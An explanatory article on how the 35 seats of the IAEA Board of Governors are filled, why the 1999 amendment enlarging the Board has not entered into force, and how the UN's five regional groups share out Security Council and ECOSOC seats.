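# Regional seat allocation on the IAEA Board and the 1999 enlargement that never took effect

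## The IAEA, its Board and the procedure for changing its Statute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the idea to December 1953, when US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such a body in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. Twelve states drafted the Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in Washington, and a conference of 86 states in New York approved it in October 1956. It came into force on 29 July 1957. The Agency now has 182 members, according to the list in the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026).

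Article III of the IAEA Statute authorizes the Agency to help states with nuclear research and nuclear power, train scientists, issue safety standards and apply safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections, records and reports the Agency uses to account for nuclear material and check that it stays in peaceful use. The IAEA (2025) reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities.

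More states are under safeguards than belong to the IAEA. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the Agency, and some of those parties have never joined the Agency. Its decisions on safeguards therefore affect a few states that have no vote in it.

### The Board and the General Conference

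Two bodies of member states run the Agency. The General Conference is the annual meeting of all members, each with one vote. The Board of Governors (the Board) has 35 members and, as InDepthNews notes, meets five times a year. Article VI.F of the Statute gives the Board authority to carry out the Agency's functions, and the Director General, who heads the staff, works under the Board's control. On the larger questions the two bodies share the work:

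| Matter | Board | General Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Submits the estimates | Approves them or returns them with recommendations |
| New members | Recommends a state | Approves the state |
| Director General | Appoints, for four years | Approves the appointment |
| Suspension of a member's rights | Recommends it | Decides, by two thirds |
| Noncompliance with safeguards | Finds it and reports it | Has no vote on the finding or the report |
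| Amendment of the Statute | Submits observations | Approves, by two thirds |

On most of these matters the Conference can act only on what the Board has sent it. It cannot rewrite a budget, for instance, or admit a state that the Board has not recommended. The Conference also approves the Agency's reports to the United Nations, except reports of noncompliance, which Article V allows the Board to send on its own decision. The wider membership, however, decides on amendments to the Statute, after the Board has commented on them.

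States disagree about whether the General Conference or the Board ranks higher. According to Mayhew, Iran has complained since 2015 that the General Conference, where every member sits, has become subordinate to a Board that most members can never join. The United Kingdom has replied that the Board is the Agency's highest policymaking body. The Statute supports the British view for everyday business, although Article VI.F makes the Board's authority subject to its responsibilities to the General Conference.

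### Why a Board seat matters

Each member of the Board has one vote. Decisions on the amount of the budget need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, and nearly all other decisions need a simple majority. "Present and voting" includes only members that vote yes or no, not those that abstain.

The Board uses these votes to approve the safeguards agreements that the Agency concludes with states. It does so under its general authority over the Agency's functions; no clause of the Statute lists this task explicitly. A safeguards agreement sets out what a state must declare and what inspectors may see, so Board members have a say in the terms before inspections begin.

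The Board also judges the inspectors' findings. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that noncompliance has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it immediately and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. For persistent violations, the General Conference may suspend the state's rights of membership on the Board's recommendation.

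The Board used these powers against Iran in 2025 and 2026. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement, as the IAEA (2026) recalled in a later Board resolution. On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), 23 states voted in favour, while China, Russia and Niger voted against. Eight states abstained, and one did not vote because it was behind with its contributions. So 26 of the 35 members counted as present and voting, and 14 votes would have been enough. Niger, whose vote counted as much as China's, had been on the Board for only a year. It was one of the eleven states whose election the IAEA (2025) announced in September 2025.

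The effect of a referral depends on the Security Council. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. A repeat is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China oppose the referral and both hold a veto in the Council. A Board majority can put a state on the Council's agenda but has little power over what follows. Still, the 2006 referral led to years of sanctions, so governments have good reason to care who sits on the Board.

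### Seats, areas and groups

Article VI of the Statute sets the composition of the Board, and a few terms are necessary to follow it.

An **area** is one of the eight geographic divisions in Article VI: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia (MESA), South East Asia and the Pacific (SEAP), and the Far East. An **area group** is the set of states that meet as members of one area, choose its candidates and decide which states to admit. A **UN regional group** is one of the five groups that UN member states use to share out elected seats. These five groups do not match the IAEA's eight areas.

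A **designated seat** is a one-year Board seat that the outgoing Board fills with a state it judges to be among the most advanced in nuclear technology. An **elected seat** is a two-year Board seat that the General Conference fills according to a quota for each area. A **floating seat** is an elected seat that two or three areas share.

The present Board has 13 designated seats and 22 elected seats, two of which are floating. Article VI lists the areas but does not assign states to them; the area groups do that.

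### The two steps of an amendment

Any member may propose an amendment to the Statute. The Director General sends the text to all members at least ninety days before the General Conference considers it, and the Board submits its observations. Under Article XVIII.C, members must then consent in two separate steps before the amendment takes effect.

Delegates to the General Conference have to approve the amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which they can do in an afternoon.

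Two thirds of all the members then have to accept the amendment. Acceptance is a state's formal consent, given after it completes its own constitutional procedure. In some countries the government can consent alone, and in others parliament has to vote. The state then deposits a document, the instrument of acceptance, with the United States, the depositary (the government that keeps the official record of a treaty).

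An amendment needs approval by two thirds of the members voting in the General Conference and acceptance by two thirds of all members. A majority of members makes a quorum in the Conference, so with 182 members a session needs 92. If exactly 92 states attended and all of them voted, 62 votes would approve an amendment, and abstentions would lower that number. Acceptance takes 122 states, however many attended the vote.

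Inaction also has a different effect at each stage. A delegation that abstains or is absent is left out when the majority is calculated, but a state that never accepts the amendment still counts towards the total, which in practice has the same effect as refusing. The Statute sets no deadline, so an amendment that falls short remains open for acceptance. States that join the Agency after the vote also count as members, so every three new members raise the required number of acceptances by two.

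Once approved, an amendment has fixed wording and is open to acceptance, but the Agency keeps working under the old text until the amendment enters into force. Recent Board elections have followed the old text. The General Conference elected eleven members in September 2025 and another eleven, including Angola, Brazil and New Zealand, on 17 September 2026, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) reported. Because terms last two years, the Board has 22 elected members, as the existing Article VI provides. The text that the Conference approved in 1999 provides for 25.

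Once an amendment enters into force, it binds every member, including those that voted against it or never accepted it. Treaty amendments usually bind only the states that agree to them, but that rule would be unworkable for the make-up of a governing body, since the Board cannot have 43 seats for some members and 35 for the rest.

Under Article XVIII.D, a member that is unwilling to accept an amendment may withdraw from the Agency by written notice to the depositary. It still owes its budget contribution for that year and remains bound by its agreements on Agency projects. This right adds little today, because the same paragraph has allowed any member to withdraw for any reason since 1962, five years after the Statute took effect.

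### Approved in 1999 and still not in force

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to Article VI that would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43 (IAEA, *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute*, 1999). By Mayhew's account, the vote was close to unanimous. The resolution urged all members to accept the amendment as soon as possible.

Member states have been slow to accept the amendment. According to the Director General's progress report, *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), it needed 120 acceptances and had 68 on 12 June 2025. This left it 52 short almost 26 years after its approval.

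The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* records two further acceptances, by Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, for a total of 70. But with 182 members, the threshold has also risen by two, to 122, so the shortfall is still 52.

Even with 122 acceptances, the amendment could not enter into force without an area list. Paragraph K of the amendment requires this list to place every member state in one of the eight areas, and the members have not agreed on one.

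The two-step procedure alone cannot explain such a long wait. Three earlier amendments to the Board's composition went through the same two steps, and the slowest took about six years. The General Conference approved them in 1961, 1970 and 1984, and they came into force in 1963, 1973 and 1990 respectively.

Governments that set up an international council on AI would have to allocate its seats before they know which states will matter most in the field. The IAEA's experience shows how hard it can be to change such an allocation later.

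## How the Board's 35 seats are filled

The Board's membership changes once a year. In June the sitting Board designates thirteen members for the coming year. In September the General Conference elects eleven more, who join the eleven it elected the year before. The new Board takes over when that session of the General Conference ends.

### The Board designates thirteen members

Under Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The article counts the production of source materials, chiefly uranium and thorium, as part of that technology, so a country can qualify partly through its mines. If any of the eight areas has no state among the ten, the Board adds that area's most advanced member. It must make these designations at least sixty days before the General Conference opens. The Board can designate the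 same states any number of times.

Under the Statute, the number of designated seats depends on how many of the eight areas the ten most advanced states come from. If they came from all eight, the Board would designate only those ten. If they all came from one, it would add a member from each of the other seven, making seventeen. With the 22 elected members, the Board could therefore have 32 to 39 seats. It has 35, thirteen of them designated, because three areas, apparently Latin America, Africa and SEAP, have no state among the ten and get one seat each. That breakdown is an inference because, as Mayhew notes, the Board told the General Conference only in 1957 which designated members were among the ten and which were added for their areas.

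Every member of the outgoing Board has a vote on the designations, including the thirteen states that hold designated seats. Those states therefore help decide whether to renew their own seats, and Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

### The General Conference elects eleven members

Article VI.A.2 allots twenty elected seats by area: five to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to MESA, and one each to SEAP and the Far East. North America has no elected seats, but the Board designates both of its members, Canada and the United States.

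The remaining two elected seats are floating, and neither is open to Latin America or the two European areas. MESA, SEAP and the Far East share one, and Africa, MESA and SEAP share the other, so a state in MESA or SEAP can compete for either.

Half of the 22 elected seats fall vacant each year because the members have agreed on a procedure for staggering the terms. The original Statute contained a sentence to prevent all the elected terms from ending together. The amended article omits it, but an IAEA note on the change pointed out that members could get the same result by agreement. At each session the President of the General Conference announces which seats are open. In 2022, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2022), the open seats were three for Latin America, two each for Western Europe and Africa, one each for Eastern Europe, MESA and SEAP, and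 one floating seat. The General Conference filled the same number of seats for each area in 1976.

The floating seats move between areas. In 2022 the open floating seat was the one that Africa cannot hold. In 2024 Egypt, Ghana and Morocco won seats (IAEA, 2024), while Algeria and Burkina Faso were halfway through the terms they had won in 2023. Africa then had five elected members against a quota of four, so one of them must have held the floating seat that Africa shares.

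### Re-election and the order of turns

Article VI.A.2(a) bars an elected member from winning a seat in the same category for the following term. But half the elected seats come up every year, so a state that leaves one September can return the next. Colombia and Pakistan won seats in 2021, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Eleven countries newly elected to IAEA board* (2021). They left in 2023 and returned in 2024.

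Some states can return without waiting a year, because the bar appears only in the clause on the twenty area seats and not in those on the two floating seats. South Korea won a seat in 2021 and another in 2023 (IAEA, 2023). Vietnam, also usually counted in the Far East, won a seat in 2021 too. Since the Far East has only one seat of its own, South Korea probably served its first term in a floating seat and its second in the area's seat.

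In 1977 the Group of 77, which represents developing countries at the Agency, opposed the bar on immediate re-election. It argued that no other international organisation had such a rule and that it treated elected members worse than designated ones, who can stay indefinitely. The United States and Canada wanted to keep it. The rule does put elected members at a disadvantage, but it also stops the larger states in an area from holding its elected seats permanently, which helps smaller states waiting for a turn.

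The Statute leaves it to each area to decide whose turn it is. The area groups have their own procedures and normally put forward only as many candidates as there are open seats, which makes the election a formality. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that a state in Africa or MESA joined the Board at average intervals of more than nine years, compared with less than six in the other areas.

If a group cannot agree, the whole General Conference chooses. That happened in 2011, when Egypt, Libya and Tanzania all wanted Africa's two open seats. Egypt Independent's *Egypt defeats ‘new’ Libya for UN atomic energy body seat* called the contest a rare display of regional disunity. Most delegates backed Egypt, and Libya did not get a seat. In 2025, Kazakhstan, which then belonged to no area group, announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East seat. The members settled the matter by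 negotiation, and the Philippines took the seat.

Groups have good reason to avoid an open vote, because it lets states from other areas decide who represents the group and disrupts the rotation for every state still waiting its turn.

### Where the eight areas came from

The areas date from the 1956 talks in Washington on the draft Statute. India was the first to suggest having eight. Its plan divided Europe into west and east and the Americas into north and south. The other four areas were South Asia, East Asia, Southeast Asia with the Pacific, and Africa with the Middle East. The negotiators kept this scheme but renamed South America as Latin America and East Asia as the Far East.

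Some delegations also proposed listing in the Statute which states belonged to which area. According to Mayhew, the negotiators did not pursue those proposals. Leaving the names out spared them a series of arguments, but it also meant that nobody could later settle a dispute over a state's area by consulting the Statute.

The most contested part of the scheme was the single area for Africa and the Middle East. At the conference that approved the Statute, Liberia proposed a ninth area so that Africa and the Middle East would each have a seat, but lost the vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria then asked for a guarantee of two elected seats for the combined area. Mexico warned that Latin America would demand the same, and the proposal failed. South Africa later said the vote was tied. In 1969, Ghana attributed the grouping to how little notice the rest of the world had taken of Africa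 before about 1957. Most of the continent was still under colonial rule when the negotiators defined the areas, and few African governments were there to object.

The amendment approved in 1970 made Africa an area of its own and joined the Middle East to South Asia, so the number of areas stayed at eight. Other plans to change the areas failed. Belgium wanted to split Africa along the Sahara, Spain wanted to merge South East Asia and the Pacific with the Far East, and Argentina proposed to reduce the number of areas to six.

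The areas' names do not show where each one ends. In 1997 the chairman of the Board drew up a list that placed every member in an area by geographical proximity, but the members never adopted it. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces the list. It put Thailand and Myanmar in South East Asia and the Pacific, but their neighbours Cambodia and Vietnam in the Far East, along with the Philippines. It put Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia, although the Far East group eventually admitted it.

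### How the Board decides who is "most advanced"

The Statute does not define "most advanced" or name anyone to measure it. In 1956, Egypt argued that states claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. No such requirement followed, and the Board has relied mostly on precedent.

The result has been very stable. In 1957 ten states held seats as the most advanced in the world or in their area: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten are on the Board today, with Russia in the Soviet seat, and all but Brazil are there by designation. West Germany and Italy had joined the designated members by 1973, and China followed in 1984. The United States remarked during the review of Article VI that began in 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members".

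Two of the thirteen designated seats rotate. Argentina and Brazil take turns in the Latin American one. Argentina held it in 1963 and Brazil in 1973, and they now change places every two years. Whichever of them is not designated takes one of the area's elected seats, so both are always on the Board:

| Term | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–24 | Designated | Elected |
| 2024–26 | Elected | Designated |
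| From 2026 | Designated | Elected |

The bar on re-election does not prevent this, because neither state ever serves two elected terms in a row. The arrangement is convenient for both, but it is hard to square with the Statute, which gives the designated seat to the Latin American member most advanced in nuclear technology. The most advanced member is unlikely to change every two years.

In Western Europe, France, Germany and the United Kingdom keep their designated seats while other states take turns in a fourth. Switzerland held the fourth seat from 2022, Finland from 2023, Belgium from 2024 and Italy from 2026. Several of these states moved directly between this seat and an elected one. In 1999 the Board formally noted "the practice of rotation within some areas", according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1999).

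Italy's turn shows how loosely the Board can interpret "most advanced". Italy has had no working nuclear power station since 1990, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. South Korea runs more than twenty power reactors and builds them abroad, yet it has to stand for election. The Statute refers to nuclear technology, not only to electricity, so research, fuel production and engineering can count in favour of Italy and Germany. Still, a ranking made from scratch would probably not place both above South Korea.

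Politics openly decided a designation in 1977. South Africa had held the designated seat for its area since the first Board, and it was a major uranium producer, which explicitly counts toward designation under Article VI. But in June of that year, as opposition to apartheid grew, the Board designated Egypt instead. Egypt had already won a floating seat until 1978, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), and its move left that seat empty a year early. The General Conference therefore elected twelve members in 1977 instead of eleven, and the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1977) lists Senegal in Egypt's former floating seat.

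South Africa recovered the seat after apartheid ended. The episode shows that a majority of the Board can remove a designated member without amending the Statute or demonstrating that the state's nuclear technology has fallen behind.

The Board has not done the same to Russia over the war in Ukraine. When the Board designated members for 2026–27, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it unacceptable that a designated member continued to violate the territorial integrity of another Agency member. But the EU acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI.A.1, and Russia kept its seat. Russia's nuclear industry is among the largest in the world, and the Statute has no test of conduct for designated members. A majority could still have left Russia out, as the 1977 decision shows, but only by disregarding the Statute's wording.

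### The criteria drawn up in the 1990s

Several governments tried to replace precedent with measurable criteria. In 1969, Belgium suggested that the Board consider installed nuclear power capacity and the ability to produce and process fuel. In 1982, Spain proposed designating the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, based on figures verified by the Agency. Neither plan won enough support.

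A more thorough attempt began in 1995. A paper on criteria for designation was before a meeting of 61 member states that February, as the IAEA reported, and in June the Board set up an expert group, open to all members, to work on the subject. Two successive Japanese ambassadors led it. The group produced a list of criteria under seven headings, each with indicators:

| Heading | Examples of indicators |
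|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors, generating capacity, ability to make major components |
| Source material and fuel cycle | Uranium production, enrichment capacity, storage of spent fuel |
| Radiation protection and nuclear safety | Independent regulator, training of personnel |
| Research and development | Research budget, journal papers, patents |
| Nuclear applications | Production of radioisotopes, uses in medicine and agriculture |
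| International collaboration | Trainees received, experts lent to the Agency, financial contributions |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation | Membership of the NPT, safeguards agreements, commitment to disarmament |

The experts graded the indicators by how measurable they were. Some, such as the number of reactors, are simple counts. Others, such as whether a country can reprocess spent fuel, are yes-or-no questions. Two, the commitments to peaceful use and to nuclear disarmament, would be difficult to measure. The experts also put question marks against financial contributions and the whole heading on safeguards and non-proliferation, because members disagreed about whether these belonged on the list.

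The list had fair support, but the group could not agree on how much weight to give each item. The chairman of the Board wrote in 1997 that agreement on the weights was not absolutely necessary and "perhaps" not "even possible".

Choosing how to weight the criteria would have amounted to choosing the members, because every government could work out which weights would favour it. The first heading includes total generating capacity, capacity per head and the nuclear share of a country's electricity. The United States ranks first by total capacity, but France has a far higher nuclear share. A heavy weight on uranium production would help Australia, which has no power reactors. Counting NPT membership would hurt India, which has never joined the treaty.

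The Board approved the list of criteria in September 1999 without weighting them. The list was to serve as a reference, and the Board did not have to apply every criterion to every candidate. The Board could therefore use it to justify nearly any plausible choice, including the existing one.

Even as a non-binding checklist, the criteria do not yet apply. The chairman proposed them in 1997 as part of a package with the enlargement of the Board and a list of states by area, and no part was to take effect before the rest. The Board kept that condition in 1999, so the criteria will come into use only once the amended Article VI is in force. The Board could have used them at any time without amending the Statute, but by tying them to the amendment, its members have kept them out of use for more than a quarter of a century.

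### The Board seated in September 2026

The present Board has thirteen states designated in June 2026, eleven whose election the IAEA announced in September 2025, and eleven that Yicai listed as elected in the vote of 17 September 2026. Members in the third column serve until September 2027 and those in the fourth until September 2028.

| Area | Designated | Elected in 2025 | Elected in 2026 | Total |
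|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | – | – | 2 |
| Latin America | Argentina | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico | 6 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia | 4 |
| Africa | South Africa | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria | 5 |
| MESA | India | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait | 4 |
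| SEAP | Australia | – | Malaysia, New Zealand | 3 |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | – | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **11** | **11** | **35** |

Latin America, the two European areas, Africa and the Far East each have exactly their quota of elected members. MESA has three against a quota of two, and SEAP has two against a quota of one, so each holds one of the floating seats. Since both areas are eligible for either seat, the result satisfies Article VI whichever one each holds. Africa had five elected members until September 2026 and is now back to four.

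Argentina's and Italy's elected terms ended in September 2026, and both stayed on the Board in designated seats. Brazil moved from a designated seat to an elected one.

Eleven of the designated members, all except Argentina and Italy, return every year. Argentina and Brazil are also always on the Board, in either a designated or an elected seat, so thirteen states have a permanent place in practice. The Agency's other 169 members share the remaining 22 seats, though those that no area group has admitted cannot in practice get onto the Board.

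## How the five UN regional groups share out seats

Only the IAEA uses the eight areas. Most other bodies in the UN system divide their seats among five UN regional groups: African, Asia-Pacific, Eastern European, Latin American and Caribbean, and Western European and Others (the Western group). The "Others" are Australia, Canada, Israel and New Zealand. The United States belongs to no group but counts as Western in elections, according to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*. With the United States included, the five groups cover all 193 UN members. The groups formally exist only for elections and ceremonies, though some also coordinate policy.

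States most want seats on the Security Council. It has five permanent members, which hold vetoes, and ten non-permanent members, which the UN General Assembly elects for two-year terms.

### From informal deals to a fixed pattern

The UN Charter does not mention the groups. Article 23 requires the General Assembly, when it elects non-permanent members of the Security Council, to consider first a state's contribution to peace and security and then "equitable geographical distribution", a phrase the article does not define. Sam Daws, in a chapter of Thakur's *What is Equitable Geographic Representation in the Twenty-first Century* (1999), writes that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, deliberately put geography second. In practice, geography has decided how many seats each region gets, and contribution has mattered mainly in the choice between states of the same region.

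The first Security Council election, in January 1946, followed an informal deal among the great powers. Latin America got two of the six non-permanent seats, and the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Western Europe and the British Commonwealth got one each. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026), the United States thought that the deal covered only the first election, while the Soviet Union regarded it as permanent. The pattern became a precedent, although China had warned the General Assembly that it left out most of Asia and should not become one.

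The deal also left open which states counted as Eastern European. Western governments used their majority to get Greece and Turkey elected to the Eastern European seat. In 1955 even the Philippines ran for it, against Yugoslavia. After 36 rounds of voting without a result, the two countries agreed to serve one year each.

Between 1945 and 1965 the UN grew from 51 members to 117, mostly because new African and Asian states joined. The 1946 deal had almost no seats for them, so they pressed for a written pattern for distributing seats and got it in stages. In 1957 the General Assembly adopted one for its General Committee, which organises the Assembly's work. The resolution grouped Western Europe with the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. France protested that the sponsors had invented this group.

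In 1963 the General Assembly approved resolution 1991 A, which amended the Charter to raise the number of non-permanent Security Council seats from six to ten. The resolution allotted five of these seats to African and Asian states, two to Latin America, two to "Western European and other States" and one to Eastern Europe. The African and Asian states later divided their five seats, with three going to Africa and two to Asia.

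The resolution, like Article VI of the IAEA Statute, names regions but not the states in them. A 1996 UN legal opinion described the groups as "based entirely on the agreement of Member States" (quoted in Reire (2025), *The absence of coordination and consensus-building mechanisms within the Eastern European Group*).

### From quota to seat

Five of the ten seats become vacant each year. In even years the Western group fills two, and the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups fill one each. In odd years the African group fills two, and the Asia-Pacific, Latin American and Eastern European groups fill one each.

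By custom, one of the African and Asia-Pacific seats on the Security Council has gone to an Arab state since 1968, with the two groups taking turns to provide it. This "Arab swing seat" works somewhat like the IAEA's floating seats, but those are set out in the Statute, whereas Security Council Report knows of no written record of the Arab seat.

Within its quota, each group chooses candidates in its own way:

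- **African group:** The continent's five subregions take turns. A subregion puts forward a candidate, committees of the African group and the African Union review it, and the African Union's Executive Council makes the final endorsement.
- **Latin American and Caribbean group:** It has no written rules, but since 2007 its members have had an understanding that they will avoid contests.
- **Asia-Pacific group:** It has no formal rotation. States announce their own candidacies, and the only subregional body that endorses candidates is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).
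- **Eastern European group:** Reire found only one endorsement in the 18 elections from 1991 to 2025, for Hungary in 1991.
- **Western group:** Any member may run. States contested seven of the group's eleven elections between 2006 and 2026.

When a group has as many candidates as seats, diplomats call it a "clean slate". The General Assembly still votes by secret ballot, and a candidate needs two thirds of the members present and voting, but no unopposed candidate has ever lost. All five seats had clean slates in both 2024 and 2025, and every winner received between 178 and 186 votes.

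A group's endorsement does not bind the General Assembly, and a state can run without it. In 2000 the African group endorsed Sudan, but Mauritius also ran and won. Challengers more often lose, as El Salvador did in 2019. It entered the Latin American race days before the election and got six votes, against 185 for the endorsed candidate, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

If a group presents too many candidates and none wins two thirds, the General Assembly keeps voting. For a single seat, the next three rounds are open only to the two leading candidates, the three after that are open to any eligible state, and the cycle repeats until someone wins. In 1979 Colombia and Cuba competed for a seat until both withdrew in favor of Mexico, which won after 155 rounds. In 2006 Guatemala and Venezuela were deadlocked for 47 rounds before Panama won the 48th. That contest led to the Latin American understanding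 of 2007. Italy and the Netherlands ended a deadlock in 2016 by agreeing to serve a year each.

### The election of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 seven states stood for five seats. Zimbabwe, which had held the African Union's endorsement since February 2024, ran unopposed and received 182 votes. Trinidad and Tobago, also unopposed, received 181. In the Western group, Portugal won 134 votes and Austria 131, while Germany was eliminated with 104.

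Germany had already served six terms. Its foreign minister blamed the defeat partly on a late start, according to PassBlue's *Five New Countries Elected to the UN Security Council’s 2027-28 Term* (2026). Germany announced its candidacy in 2019, while Austria had announced its own about 15 years before the vote.

The Asia-Pacific group had one seat and two candidates. Kyrgyzstan had the support of the other Central Asian states and had never served on the Council. The Philippines had ASEAN's endorsement and had served four times. Since the group as a whole had not chosen between them, the General Assembly had to:

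| Round | Kyrgyzstan | Philippines | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 85 | 127 |
| 2 | 110 | 81 | 128 |
| 3 | 123 | 68 | 128 |
| 4 | 142 | 49 | 128 |

The first and last counts come from UN Geneva's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (2026), and the two between them come from The Manila Times' *PH loses bid for UN Security Council non-permanent seat* (2026). The number of votes needed rose by one after the first round because one more state cast a valid vote.

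Kyrgyzstan won a majority in the first round, which would have been enough under a simple-majority rule. In the third round it was still five votes short of the majority it needed. The fourth round was the last one restricted to the two leading candidates, so another deadlock would have let other Asia-Pacific states enter the race. At least 19 states then stopped voting for the Philippines. Governments often abandon a candidate that looks likely to lose, and some may also have wanted to end the voting.

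Analysts cited in *Philippines' UN defeat* (Beltran, 2026) attributed the result to Kyrgyzstan's perceived neutrality and Central Asia's under-representation. Kazakhstan was the only Central Asian state that had served before. The ballot was secret, so these explanations are hard to test.

### Seats per member

The quotas give some groups far more seats for their size than others. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which has 54 members and a broader remit, uses the same five groups, with quotas that the General Assembly set in 1971. Group memberships in the table come from the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*, with the United States counted as Western.

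| Group | Members | Non-permanent Security Council seats | Members per seat | ECOSOC seats | Members per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 3 | 18.0 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 2 | 27.0 | 11 | 4.9 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 2 | 16.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Western | 29 | 2 | 14.5 | 13 | 2.2 |

In both bodies, the Western group has the most seats per member and the Asia-Pacific group the fewest. Counting permanent members widens the gap on the Security Council. The Western group then has five seats, one for every six members, and the Asia-Pacific group has three, one for every eighteen.

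The Security Council's permanent members do not compete for its other seats. If the remaining states in each group took strict turns, a Western state would begin a two-year term every 26 years and an Asia-Pacific state every 53.

### The case for the groups and the case against

Quotas make the results predictable and guarantee every region a place. Without them, the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups could fill all ten non-permanent seats on the Security Council if they voted together, because they now have 141 members between them, more than two thirds of the UN. In 1961, states from these regions held five of the six non-permanent seats that existed then. The two European groups therefore have as much reason as anyone to keep the quotas.

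Supporters also argue that the groups give small states a turn, but a group's quota guarantees nothing to its individual members. The claim comes closest to being true in Africa, where rotation should eventually reach every country, although Nigeria returned to the Security Council ahead of its turn, only two years after its 2010–11 term. In the Asia-Pacific group, which has no rotation, Japan has served for 24 years, while Kyrgyzstan waited more than three decades after joining the UN to be elected. PassBlue counts 59 other states that have never served.

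Critics object that clean slates turn elections into formalities. Defenders usually point to the General Assembly's power to refuse a candidate, a weak safeguard because it has never refused an unopposed one. A more effective check is that another member of the group can enter the race, as Slovenia did in 2023, when it beat Belarus, a close ally of Russia. Contests also have drawbacks, because candidates campaign for years and some offer development aid or promise to raise or avoid particular issues on the Council. A small state with few diplomats may only be able to win a seat through an agreed turn.

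The groups' boundaries also date from the Cold War. The Eastern European group contains Russia and Belarus as well as eleven members of the European Union. Reire argues that Russia's presence makes a common position impossible and reduces the group to a formality. The group almost never endorses a candidate, which partly supports this view. Yet in eight of the 18 elections from 1991 to 2025, only one candidate stood for its seat. States can evidently share out seats without agreeing on much else, but they fail to do so when a candidacy involves an issue that divides them.

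Several people have proposed redrawing the groups. In 1996 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, listed seven possible groups. His list kept Europe in two parts, put all the Americas in one group and broke up the Asia-Pacific group, with the Middle East joining the Maghreb states of North Africa. Terence O'Brien, a former New Zealand ambassador to the UN, also favoured having more groups, each smaller and more homogeneous, as Thakur recounts.

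Smaller groups would probably agree on candidates more easily, but there would be more boundaries between groups to argue about. The IAEA has had eight areas since 1957, and its members still dispute where some states belong. The main obstacle to a fairer split would also remain. Unless the Council grows, one group can gain a seat only if another loses one.

### Five groups and eight areas

Three of the UN groups correspond roughly to one IAEA area each. The other two divide among several, as the Board seated in September 2026 shows:

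| UN regional group | Areas its Board members represent | Board seats |
|---|---|---|
| African | Africa | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | MESA, SEAP, Far East | 8 |
| Eastern European | Eastern Europe | 4 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | Latin America | 6 |
| Western | Western Europe, North America, SEAP | 12 |

The division benefits some Western states. Canada would have to compete with European countries for a Security Council seat, but it has a designated seat at the IAEA. Australia and New Zealand also belong to the Western group at the UN, but at the IAEA they are in SEAP with Malaysia. New Zealand's election in September 2026 therefore filled a seat that an Asian state could otherwise have held, and did not count against Western Europe's quota.

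Asia-Pacific states that compete for Security Council seats may have no reason to compete for seats on the IAEA Board. Kuwait, Malaysia and the Philippines, for example, compete for the same two Security Council seats, but each belongs to a different IAEA area. They can still compete for a floating Board seat that is open to all three areas.

A state's place in one system does not determine its place in the other, because the members of each body decide for themselves. Kazakhstan has been in a different group in each of three bodies. *Kyrgyzstan Wins Historic UN Security Council Seat, Earns Kazakhstan’s Backing* (Kemelova, 2026) notes that Kazakhstan served on the Security Council in 2017–18. It held an Asia-Pacific seat there. *Regional Groups*, a list from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, places it in the Eastern European group in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body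 in Geneva. The same list puts Japan and Argentina in the Western group and China in a group of its own. At the IAEA, Kazakhstan joined the Far East group years after its Security Council term.

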